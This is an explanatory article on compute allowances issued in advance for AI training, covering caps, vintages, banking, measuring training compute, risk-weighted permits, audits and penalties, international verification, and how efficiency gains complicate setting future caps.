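# Compute allowances issued in advance as a way to govern AI training

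## What a compute allowance for a future year is

A compute allowance is a permit to use a stated amount of computing power for training an artificial intelligence (AI) system. One or more governments would limit the total computing power that developers may use for training in a given year, divide that total into allowances, and give or sell them to developers. Anyone training a large model that year would need enough allowances to cover the computing power used. The idea comes from pollution control, where the European Union and others run markets in permits to emit carbon dioxide. No country runs such a market for AI training.

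An authority can issue allowances before the year they apply to. In 2027, for example, it could give a developer a permit for training in 2030, when no limit on training is in force yet and governments are perhaps still negotiating one. The main hope is that this will build political support for the limit. Allowances for 2030 are worth money only if the limit takes effect, so a company that owns them has a reason to want it.

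### Training compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer trains a network by feeding it data and changing the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s (a round figure, for illustration) perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Five thousand such chips would take about 58 days to perform the same amount of training compute.

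According to Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, the training of the most advanced language models was approaching 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2026. Developers spend this much because it has paid off. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, review the evidence, much of which takes the form of "scaling laws". These are formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs. For language models the usual measure of error, the loss, reflects how badly the model predicts the next word of a text, and it falls roughly as a power of training compute:

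loss ≈ a × (training compute)^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants for a given type of model. Under such a formula every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Progress is therefore steady but ever more expensive, since each further cut of that size costs ten times as much compute as the one before. Later researchers found that the curves have a somewhat different shape from the one first published, but they still found strong returns to scale.

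A model with a lower loss is not necessarily more useful or more dangerous. Sastry and colleagues point out that scaling laws are less reliable for predicting performance on particular tasks, where an ability can appear suddenly as models grow. (Some researchers attribute part of this suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.) Better training methods also produce more capable models from the same compute, and some specialised systems perform impressively with little compute. Training compute is therefore a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a permit system that counts it can limit capabilities only roughly.

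According to the figures Sastry and colleagues use, the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023, growing by a factor of 350 million. Over the same period, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, a less than hundredfold increase. The rest of the growth came mainly from investors paying for ever larger collections of chips. A limit on training compute would therefore mainly affect decisions about spending, which leave physical traces.

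### Why governments can regulate it

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a copy of data or an algorithm can make another. The United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. But chips are what economists call excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Computing power that one user is using is also unavailable to anyone else. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can turn customers away.

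Large-scale training is also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU), the dominant kind of chip in AI work, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. The buildings can be as large as several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and need planning permission and a power supply. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Finding the building also reveals little about the work inside it. An inspector has to rely on the owner's records for that, which raises questions of privacy and commercial secrecy.

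Compute can be counted, too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices among the things that inspectors could examine. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, notes that cloud companies already track use by the GPU-hour because they bill for it. But a chip's rated capacity can depend on how it is measured. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from manufacturers' datasheets with ratings from empirical calibration, and found that the two differed by about 10 percent for one chip and 74 percent for another. They are promoting their own metering system, and they say that nobody can reproduce the calibrated values from the datasheets, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. Even so, an allowance has to count the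 operations that chips performed, not the number they could perform according to their datasheets.

Finally, a handful of companies dominate the chips' design, their fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints their finest patterns, so a regulator could start tracking the chips from a short list of sellers. Few buyers can train the largest models, too.

Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments could use compute to see who is developing AI, to influence who builds what and how fast, and to enforce rules. They disagree among themselves about which of these uses would be wise. They also warn that such controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing. A system of allowances would presumably follow that advice by covering only training above a set size.

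### Caps, vintages and a worked example

The following example uses two imaginary developers, A and B, with invented figures. Each allowance covers one unit of training compute. A unit is 10^25 FLOP, which is also the European Union's AI Act threshold for extra duties on general-purpose models. In the past, A used 60 percent of all training compute and B used 40 percent.

The cap is the total of all allowances for one year. In the example, the caps are 100 units for year 1, 200 for year 2 and 400 for year 3. If the authority bases allowances on past use, which is one of several possible rules, the two developers receive the following amounts.

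| Units of 10^25 FLOP | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Developer A | 60 | 120 | 240 | 420 |
| Developer B | 40 | 80 | 160 | 280 |

The cap for year 1 totals 10^27 FLOP, which Bornstein and Bedi estimate is about enough for a single leading model. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not a forecast.

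Every allowance has a vintage, the first year in which its holder may normally use it. If the rules permit borrowing, the holder may also use it before its vintage year. Banking means keeping an unused allowance for a later year. If A uses 50 units in year 1 and banks the other 10, it can use 130 in year 2. If it instead borrows 10 units from year 2, it can use 70 in year 1 and 110 in year 2. The three-year total stays at 700 units either way, but the amount of training in a single year can change, so a year's cap does not strictly limit training in that year when banking or borrowing is allowed.

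The last term is the binding date, the day from which the law forbids training above the set size without allowances and punishes those who do it. Before that day, an allowance is a claim on a system that has not yet begun to operate.

### One allowance from issue to retirement

Suppose the limit takes effect on 1 January 2030, the start of year 1. In 2027 the authority creates an allowance and records it in a register with a serial number, an amount (10^25 FLOP), a vintage (2030) and an owner (developer B). The allowance doesn't change how much B may train in 2027, because no limit is in force yet.

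In 2028 B decides that it will need less compute in 2030 than it had expected, and sells the allowance to A. The authority changes the owner's name in the register. No chip has done any work under the allowance yet, and the sale leaves the cap for 2030 at 100 units. The price A will pay depends on how much it expects to need the allowance in 2030 and how likely it thinks the cap is to actually bind by then.

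In 2030 A trains a large model. The run takes 30 units of compute, so A must give up 30 allowances, including the one it bought from B. The authority checks the amount and cancels the allowances in the register so that nobody can use them again. This cancellation is called retirement. If A had trained less that year, it would have banked the allowance from B if the rules permitted banking. Otherwise the allowance would have expired.

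If governments fail to agree and no limit is in force in 2030, A can train its model without allowances. The entry in the register is then worthless, and A has lost what it paid B two years earlier.

### Issue, use and the binding date

The story contains three dates that can be set separately: the date the allowance is issued, its vintage, and the binding date, when the limit takes effect. The authority chooses the first two but probably can't set the binding date alone, since that takes a law, or a treaty if several states are to share the limit. People easily confuse the three dates because they nearly coincide in an ordinary permit system, where the limit is already in force and the authority issues each year's allowances in that year. The table shows what happens when the dates differ.

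| Issued | First usable | Limit binds from | Position of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | They receive allowances in the year in which they need them. |
| 2027 | 2030 | 2030 | They hold allowances for about three years before they need them. |
| 2027 | 2030 | 2032 | In 2030 and 2031 they may train with or without allowances. |
| 2027 | 2030 | 2029 | In 2029 they may not train above the set size at all, unless they can borrow. |

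The second row is the case of A and B. When a government issues allowances in 2027 for 10^27 FLOP of training in 2030, it settles who will hold the permissions for 2030. The rules for 2027 stay the same, so the government has not approved any extra training for that year.

The third row creates a problem if the rules permit banking. If the limit binds only from 2032, no developer has any reason to retire an allowance in 2030 or 2031. A and B will keep them all, and in 2032, year 3 of the example, they will hold 700 units between them although the cap for that year is 400. An authority that delayed the binding date without changing the rest of the schedule would therefore loosen the limit just as it began to apply. It could avoid this by cancelling the older vintages, but the people who had paid for them would have cause to complain.

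In the fourth row, the limit takes effect before the first allowance can be used, which amounts to a one-year pause in large-scale training. Some governments might want such a pause, but they ought to choose it deliberately, not cause it by accident through mismatched dates.

### Existing proposals

Several writers have proposed permits for AI computing. Christoph would have a regulator cap the compute used for high-stakes training runs in a given period and let developers trade permits. Developers who can show stronger safeguards would need fewer permits. Bornstein and Bedi would apply tradable allowances to deployment, the running of finished models for users, to reward efficiency and reduce emissions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its "Plan A," countries cap their production of computing hardware and robots and auction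 tradable permits to build them.

None of the three is a plan for advance issue, which would hand out training allowances for several future years before an agreement to limit training is in force. Nobody appears to have published such a plan. Christoph's permits do cover training, but he describes a cap for one period at a time and does not say whether developers could obtain permits for later periods. Bornstein and Bedi describe cap-and-trade as a system in which a governing body distributes allowances each year.

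Plan A involves a form of advance sale, because companies must buy a permit before they build. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats this as an advantage over a tax on existing hardware, since a payment due before construction is harder to escape. In the passage the paper quotes, however, companies buy their permits after the countries have agreed on the cap. A permit to build also differs from a permit to train, because the owner of a chip can use it for either training or deployment, and for years.

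The components of such a plan exist in public work, but no public plan combines them. A fuller plan may exist under another name, such as quotas or credits, or in unpublished government work. Evidence on issuing allowances early has to come from outside AI, mainly from pollution markets in which authorities have sold permits years ahead.

### Compute futures

Financial exchanges have meanwhile begun to prepare compute futures, which sound similar to these allowances. A compute future fixes today the price of renting AI chips on a later date. In May CME Group (2026), a large operator of derivatives exchanges, announced such contracts with the data company Silicon Data, to let AI developers and cloud companies protect themselves against price swings. In August CME Group (2026) said there would be one contract for Nvidia's H100 chip and one for its newer B200, each tied to an index of hourly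 rents and representing a month's rent. Trading would start on 5 October if the regulator had no objection. Li and colleagues give the size of a contract as 730 GPU-hours and mention a rival plan that Nodal Exchange and Compute Desk announced on 3 September.

The regulator, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has moved more slowly than the exchanges hoped. The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have approval by early October. On 29 October, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the commission had received more than 100 responses to its request for input and that the exchanges were still preparing to launch.

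A compute future is settled in cash, so it gives the holder no right to chips, and it gives no permission to train. Suppose developer A buys 100 contracts at an hourly rent of 2 dollars and the rent rises to 3 dollars (again invented figures). A gains one dollar on each of 73,000 GPU-hours, or 73,000 dollars, which offsets the higher rent. A must still find chips to rent, and once a limit on training binds, it must also hold allowances for the training it does on them. The quantities also differ. At the illustrative chip speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, one contract corresponds to about 10^21 FLOP, so it would take some 9,500 contracts to cover the rent for a single unit of 10^25 FLOP.

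The price of a compute future and the price of an allowance could move in opposite directions. A lower cap makes allowances scarcer and so more expensive. It also means that some chips can't legally be used for training, and their rents may fall unless the owners find enough other work for them running finished models.

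## What one allowance permits and how its use is checked

A compute future counts GPU-hours, while the allowances of developers A and B count operations. A future's unit only has to be good enough to set a price. With an allowance, the authority must establish how many units a particular developer used, and the developer may dispute the count. An authority could choose among at least four units.

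| Unit | What it measures | Who can measure it | What escapes the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP used in training | Operations that chips performed to train a model | The developer; roughly, the data-centre operator | Better training methods, and any work that the definition leaves out |
| Chip-hours | How long chips worked on training | The data-centre operator, from its bills | Differences in speed between chips, and how fully the developer used them |
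| Chips owned | The hardware that a developer holds | Chipmakers, sellers and a chip register | Rented chips, and what the chips did |
| Data-centre capacity | Power supply, in megawatts | Electricity companies, planning offices, analysts of satellite images | Small sites, and what the chips did |

Chips and buildings are the easiest to count. One company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, but it looked only for large sites.

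A limit on hardware would set only an upper bound on a developer's training, and it would also restrict the chips that serve users. Hardware figures are more useful as a check on the training a developer declares. If a developer's chips could have performed 200 units of compute in a year and it declares 60 units of training, it should be able to show what the chips did the rest of the time.

Chip-hours come closer to actual use, but an hour on a 2030 chip will probably yield more operations than an hour on a 2027 chip, so the authority would need a conversion table. The compute futures of CME Group and Silicon Data rely on one. Li and colleagues describe the futures' unit as one H100 chip running 16-bit calculations for one hour, with preset coefficients for other chips. Such coefficients would be contentious. For two Chinese chips, the Ascend 910B and the Muxi C500, Li and colleagues found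 a gap of about 31 percent between calibrated and datasheet ratings, in the opposite direction from the gaps for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. A table based on datasheets might therefore favour one country's hardware over another's.

Chip-hours also don't measure how much useful computation the chips performed. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026), a small project on reading chemical diagrams, lists one run that performed about 1.2 × 10^19 useful FLOP in 22.9 hours and another that performed about 3.7 × 10^18 in 37.9 hours. The number of chips in each run is unverified, so the comparison is rough.

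FLOP are the closest of the four units to what a cap on training is meant to limit, and there are two common ways to estimate them. The hardware-based method uses this formula:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed achieved during training. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of language models, uses this method, from the European Union's guidelines, to report the compute for each stage of training. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the usual 16-bit calculations, so at 40 percent utilisation it sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the chip speed in the earlier examples.

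The data-centre operator knows how many chips it rented out, for how long, and their peak speed. Utilisation is harder for an outsider to establish, and developers don't always record it. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes how one team trained small language models on machine-made text, bases its compute estimate on an assumed utilisation of 20 percent because the team had not tracked it for every job. If the true figure were 40 percent, the estimate would be half the actual compute.

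The architecture-based method starts from the model. For a standard language model, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of adjustable weights in use and T is the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion weights reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

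In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest checking a declaration by comparing the two estimates. The estimates come from different records, so a developer who wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify both sets of records consistently.

The EU accepts a 30 percent margin of error in developers' compute estimates, though developers must record how they made them, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. This does little harm when the law only depends on whether a model is above a threshold, since most models are well above or below it. But with allowances, every unit costs money. A declared run of 30 units could have taken anything from 21 to 39, and the developer would have good reason to declare the lowest figure it could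 defend.

### What counts as training

Even with a perfect meter, checking compute use requires a rule about which operations to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large, general body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and post-training, the further training that turns the result into a useful product. The EU's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning on selected data and the generation of synthetic data (training data that other models produce).

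In reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training, the model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Generating the answers is inference, which means running a model to produce output. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) puts the compute at 8N operations per token, 2N for generating the answer and 6N for changing the weights. If A uses 40 units on reinforcement learning, 10 go to generation and 30 to weight changes. A rule that counts only weight changes would miss the 10 units of generation, and one that counts only pre-training would miss all 40.

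The proportions also depend on the method. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds the compute used to run the answers through a second, fixed copy of the model for comparison, which raises the total to 10N. The *Thomson* developers set aside 32 more chips in each reinforcement-learning stage for a model that scored the answers. They included those chips in their declared total, but a less careful developer might have treated them as ordinary inference.

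Synthetic data can shift even more of the work out of training. In *It's All Training*, generating text took 10,804 of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours and training took 4,936, so a count limited to training would have covered less than a third of the computing. The total excludes the team's use of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied examples for training some of the text generators. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar purchases in dollars, about $2,800, because a customer who pays for a model's output doesn't know how much computing went into it. These sums are small, but a large developer could obtain much of its data this way, and the seller's records would show only service to a customer.

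Counting all data generation creates problems. Developers discard much of what they generate. In *It's All Training*, only 6,145 of the 16,044 GPU-hours went into producing the final body of text, and the rest was exploratory. Developers can also train several models on the same text. If A generates text with 10 units of compute and then trains three models on it, A should give up 10 allowances in total for the text, not 10 for each model.

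Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that when a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation, the EU counts the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total. This makes sense for a threshold that decides which safety duties apply. Under a cap, the same rule would deduct the same operations from the developer's allowance twice, so the authority couldn't simply copy the EU's definition.

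Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in a model's weights, and listing the exceptions. That seems the better starting point for allowances too, since developers have less to gain from relabelling work under a broad rule. But the regulator needs more information to apply it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that tracking inference is more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because the regulator has to learn what the compute was for. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme avoids having to decide what counts as training by counting only inference, which leaves training without a limit.

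A developer might also split one run into several, which Christoph lists among the problems of a permit system that covers only training above a set size. A regulator could address this by adding up all the compute that goes into the same weights, no matter who uses it or when. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a more lenient rule in EU law, under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If an allowance system adopted the same rule, another company could add almost 10 units to a 30-unit model without any allowances.

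### Why a unit fixed early is riskier

These definitions change quickly. In 2025 the European Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The final version, published that July, raised the figure tenfold to 10^23 FLOP, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before several companies released models specialised in reasoning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute thresholds may need very frequent updating as training methods improve.

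An authority that issues allowances in 2027 for use in 2030 has to guess what training will look like by then. Suppose it counts only pre-training, and by 2030 developers A and B use as much compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data as for pre-training (an invented proportion). They can then use 200 units of compute under the year 1 cap of 100, because half of it isn't counted.

The authority could widen the definition in 2030 to cover everything. The cap would again limit the developers to 100 units, but A's 60 allowances would cover only half the project it had planned, and A could reasonably object that it no longer has what it was given or paid for. If the authority also gave every holder a second allowance for each one it has, A would be satisfied, but the developers could do 200 units of training under a cap meant to allow 100.

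An authority that issues allowances one year at a time faces the same changes in technology, but it can adjust the definition and the cap together before anyone owns allowances for that year. An authority that issues allowances early could at least state in each one that the measurement rules of the vintage year will apply, and limit how far those rules may change. Buyers would then know about the risk and pay less.

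The definition of an "operation" needs a date because the number formats used in training change. Chips perform more operations per second when they store numbers with fewer digits, and developers have moved towards such formats. Ten operations on 4-bit numbers are not obviously equivalent to ten on 16-bit numbers. A rule written around today's formats may not cover those in use in 2030.

### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

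So far, one allowance has covered one unit of compute for every developer. In Christoph's scheme, the rate depends on the developer's safeguards. The regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. Independent evaluations of each developer then inform a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits that developer owes.

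Christoph gives no formula, but the simplest reading is

permits owed = training compute × multiplier

In an example with invented multipliers, a run of 50 units requires 40 permits from a developer with good safeguards (a multiplier of 0.8) and 75 from one with poor safeguards (a multiplier of 1.5). The second developer has a financial reason to improve its safeguards to the first's level as long as doing so costs less than the 35 extra permits.

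The multiplier also changes how much training the cap allows. With 100 permits in circulation, developers can perform 125 units of training if every developer has a multiplier of 0.8, but only about 67 if every developer has a multiplier of 1.5. A government that wanted a firm ceiling on training compute would have to keep the average multiplier at or above 1, or issue fewer permits as safeguards improved.

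A lot of money would then depend on the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits, from limited checks of a system to continuous verification that can withstand deception. It also concludes that even the best current third-party assessments lack key features that are standard in more established industries. Before a training run, the developer also wants to know how many permits to buy, but evaluators can't test the model yet. The authority could set a provisional multiplier based on the developer's security and earlier models, then correct it after training, but Christoph doesn't discuss this.

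He also doesn't discuss what happens to permits a developer already holds when its multiplier changes, which is a serious gap if permits are issued years ahead. Suppose A receives its 60 allowances for year 1 in 2027, when its multiplier is 0.8, and expects to train 75 units. If evaluators have raised the multiplier to 1.5 by 2030, the same 60 allowances cover only 40 units, a little over half of what A expected.

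The authority could protect A by fixing the multiplier when it issues the allowances. But then a developer whose safeguards had got worse would keep its old advantage for years, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme. Trade would also be more awkward, because if A sold allowances to B, they would need to know whose multiplier applied, and allowances with different multipliers would sell at different prices.

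It seems better to apply the user's multiplier in the year of use. Ten allowances then cover 12.5 units for a developer at 0.8 and about 6.7 units for one at 1.5, so the safer developer can usually afford to pay more for them. But the authority can reduce what everyone's allowances cover by raising all the multipliers, without officially changing the cap. Christoph compares his scheme to bank capital rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and acknowledges that those rules involve the same trade-offs between measurability, gaming and enforcement.

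### From declaration to penalty

A yearly cycle could begin before training starts. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training. Under an allowance system, auditors would learn from this notice which data centre to watch and which records to ask for. After the end of the year, each developer would declare its training compute, along with the number of chips, hours, utilisation, number of weights and number of tokens used to calculate it.

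Auditors would then check some of the declarations. Christoph favours random audits with escalating penalties. He aims to make compliance cheaper than evasion, not to police every run as it happens. The authority would retire the allowances that match each declaration, and the developer would have to make up any shortfall an audit revealed.

Suppose B has 40 allowances for year 1, declares 40 units and gives up all 40 allowances. Its true use was 45 units. If an allowance costs 10 million dollars (an invented price), B has saved 50 million. If it faces a one-in-five chance of an audit that finds the error, the fine must exceed 250 million dollars before cheating loses money on average. In general, cheating doesn't pay if

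chance of detection × fine per missing allowance > price of an allowance

Doubling the chance of detection halves the fine the authority needs. Li and colleagues use a similar condition in their metering system, tying the frequency of spot checks to what an operator could gain by overstating its capacity.

A fine alone can fail to enforce the cap, even when auditors catch everyone. If the fine is 10 million dollars per missing allowance, no developer will pay more than that for an allowance. Once the market price reaches 10 million, developers can train more and pay the fine, so the cap no longer holds. The authority could also deduct the missing allowances from the developer's allowances for the next year. B would then start year 2 with 75 allowances instead of 80, and the total over the two years would stay within the cap.

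Honest mistakes complicate this. B's true figure of 45 is 12.5 percent above its declaration, well within the 30 percent margin that the EU accepts. To fine B, an authority would have to require more accurate measurement than any current rule does.

### Records for saved allowances

An allowance that B banks in 2030 and uses in 2035 is legitimate only if B had it to spare in 2030. If B understated its compute that year by 5 units, it kept 5 allowances that it should have given up, and it can use or sell them in any later year. Without banking, those 5 would have expired with the other 2030 allowances. Whether or not the authority fined B, the error would not have increased the compute permitted in later years.

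Auditors must therefore be able to reopen old declarations for as long as the allowances from those years remain valid, and probably for some time after. By then the chips may be gone, the staff may have left and the company may have merged with another. Even recent records have gaps. In *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, timing logs survived for about 318 hours of training, and an estimate that includes the untimed early runs is 370 to 410 hours, even though this was a single research project reported in the same year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose or even track the exact compute they use in training.

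Cryptographic commitments could stop B from rewriting its 2030 logs in 2034. A commitment is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but if the developer later produces the file, anyone can use the commitment to check that it hasn't changed. B could give the authority commitments to its logs during 2030 and keep the logs themselves secret until an audit. B could still record false figures in the first place. It could also lose the files, so the authority would need to treat a missing log as a violation.

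### What inspectors can verify now

How much inspectors can verify depends on whom they are inspecting. A government that regulates companies on its own territory can give inspectors the legal right to enter data centres and to demand bills, electricity records and training logs. It can then compare the two estimates of compute with each other and with the hardware. This requires skilled staff and laws that oblige developers and cloud companies to keep the records, but it doesn't require new chips.

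Rival states have a harder task, because neither will trust the other's reports or want foreign inspectors reading its files. In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that intelligence agencies and militaries will use the same kinds of chips. They say their optimism also depends on political will.

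One of the two approaches uses confidential computing, a feature of recent chips such as the H100 that lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. The developer's machines first produce commitments to the code, the data and the weights. The developer later brings the files to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments and test whether the computation followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

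The other approach gets the commitments from new devices attached to the network that links the chips. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, though they say the cost and difficulty at large scale remain unclear. New features inside the AI chips would take several years to spread, and states might not trust them, because no one can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also proposes equipment that could be added to existing data centres. It is a working draft in which he invites specialists to point out mistakes, so it is not yet evidence that the equipment would work.

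Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known sites. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden data centres. They consider current methods technically sufficient for the first two, partly because inspectors could shut down a data centre or halt chip production as a last resort. Their conclusion is less reassuring for an allowance system, which has to let permitted training continue and count it correctly. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off far more easily than they can confirm that a training run used 30 units rather than 39.

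Finding hidden sites is the hardest of the three tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect data centres of about 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, which draw roughly 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and an installation of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. They note that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, whose program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. If the owner actively hides the site, they can't rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected.

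At the chip speed used for A and B, 10,000 chips running all year perform about 13 units of training, roughly an eighth of the year 1 cap. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would perform about 126 units, more than the whole cap. The same site would matter less in year 3, when the cap is 400 units, unless better training methods had made each unit more valuable by then.

These estimates also matter for the date of issue. An authority that issued allowances in 2027 for use in 2030 would have three years to prepare the checks. That may be enough for a national system built on records and inspections. For an agreement between rival states, however, Harack and colleagues had in mind five years of serious effort, so the first allowances might become usable before either side could verify how the other used them.

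## How many allowances to issue for each future year

If the authority issues allowances in 2027 for use in 2030, 2031 and 2032, it must decide how many to issue years before anyone knows what developers will be able to do with a unit of compute. It would face this problem even if inspectors could count every operation exactly.

The schedule of caps limits how fast training compute can grow. For A and B, the cap doubles each year, from 100 units to 200 and then 400. Before 2023, training compute grew about fourfold a year, so the schedule would hold it well below its old trend. Capability growth would slow by much less, because developers also learn to get more out of each operation.

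### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency of training methods since a reference year. If the reference year is year 1 and developers use the whole cap,

effective compute in year t = cap in year t × efficiency gain since year 1

The table assumes that methods improve threefold a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, in units | 100 | 200 | 400 |
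| Efficiency gain since year 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Effective compute | 100 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Cap at which effective compute only doubles each year | 100 | 67 | 44 |

If methods become three times as efficient each year, the developers can do with 400 units in year 3 what would have taken 3,600 units with the methods of year 1. An authority that wanted effective compute to double each year would then have to cut the cap by a third each year. In general, each year's cap can be at most the previous year's cap multiplied by the desired growth factor for effective compute and divided by the growth factor for efficiency. With threefold efficiency gains, the cap has to shrink for any target below threefold growth.

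If compute grew fourfold and efficiency threefold each year without a cap, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year and double about every 3.3 months. Under the caps for A and B, it would grow sixfold a year and double about every 4.6 months. The schedule halves the rate at which compute doubles but reduces the rate for effective compute by only 28 percent. Even if the cap stayed at 100 units, effective compute would double about every 7.5 months.

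Like training compute, effective compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The cap also applies to all developers together, so it doesn't set a limit for each model. In year 1, A could train six models with 10 units each or one with 60, and if it bought all of B's allowances, it could train one with 100. Developers can also keep training an old model, so a model finished in year 3 may have used compute from years 1 and 2 too.

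### How fast training methods improve

The threefold figure appears in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which takes it from work by Ho and colleagues (2024) on the pre-training of language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to methods improving between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

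| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute in year 3 with a cap of 400 | Year 3 cap that would hold effective compute to 400 | Total gain from 2027 to 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | about 1,300 | 123 | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 3,600 | 44 | 243-fold |
| 5.3-fold | about 11,200 | 14 | about 4,200-fold |

An authority aiming for an effective compute of 400 in year 3 therefore doesn't know whether the cap should be slightly higher than in year 1 or about 86 percent lower. The true range is probably wider, because Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training and used models released up to 2023. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning and other post-training, which adds to the gains from pre-training.

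Issuing allowances earlier makes the error larger. If the authority decides in 2027 how many allowances to issue for 2032, it has to forecast five years of progress, and the highest and lowest rates in the table give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 220. If it waits until 2031, it has to forecast only one year, the difference falls to a factor of three, and it has four more years of data.

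### Whether a cap would slow the improvement

Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a cap might also reduce the efficiency gain. To look for evidence, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he added up the operations in all the experiments it reported.

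Many of the totals are tiny. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design used in most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. One allowance of 10^25 FLOP would cover 250,000 such projects. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these needed a lot of hardware for a short time, so Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing the memory that training needs among many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

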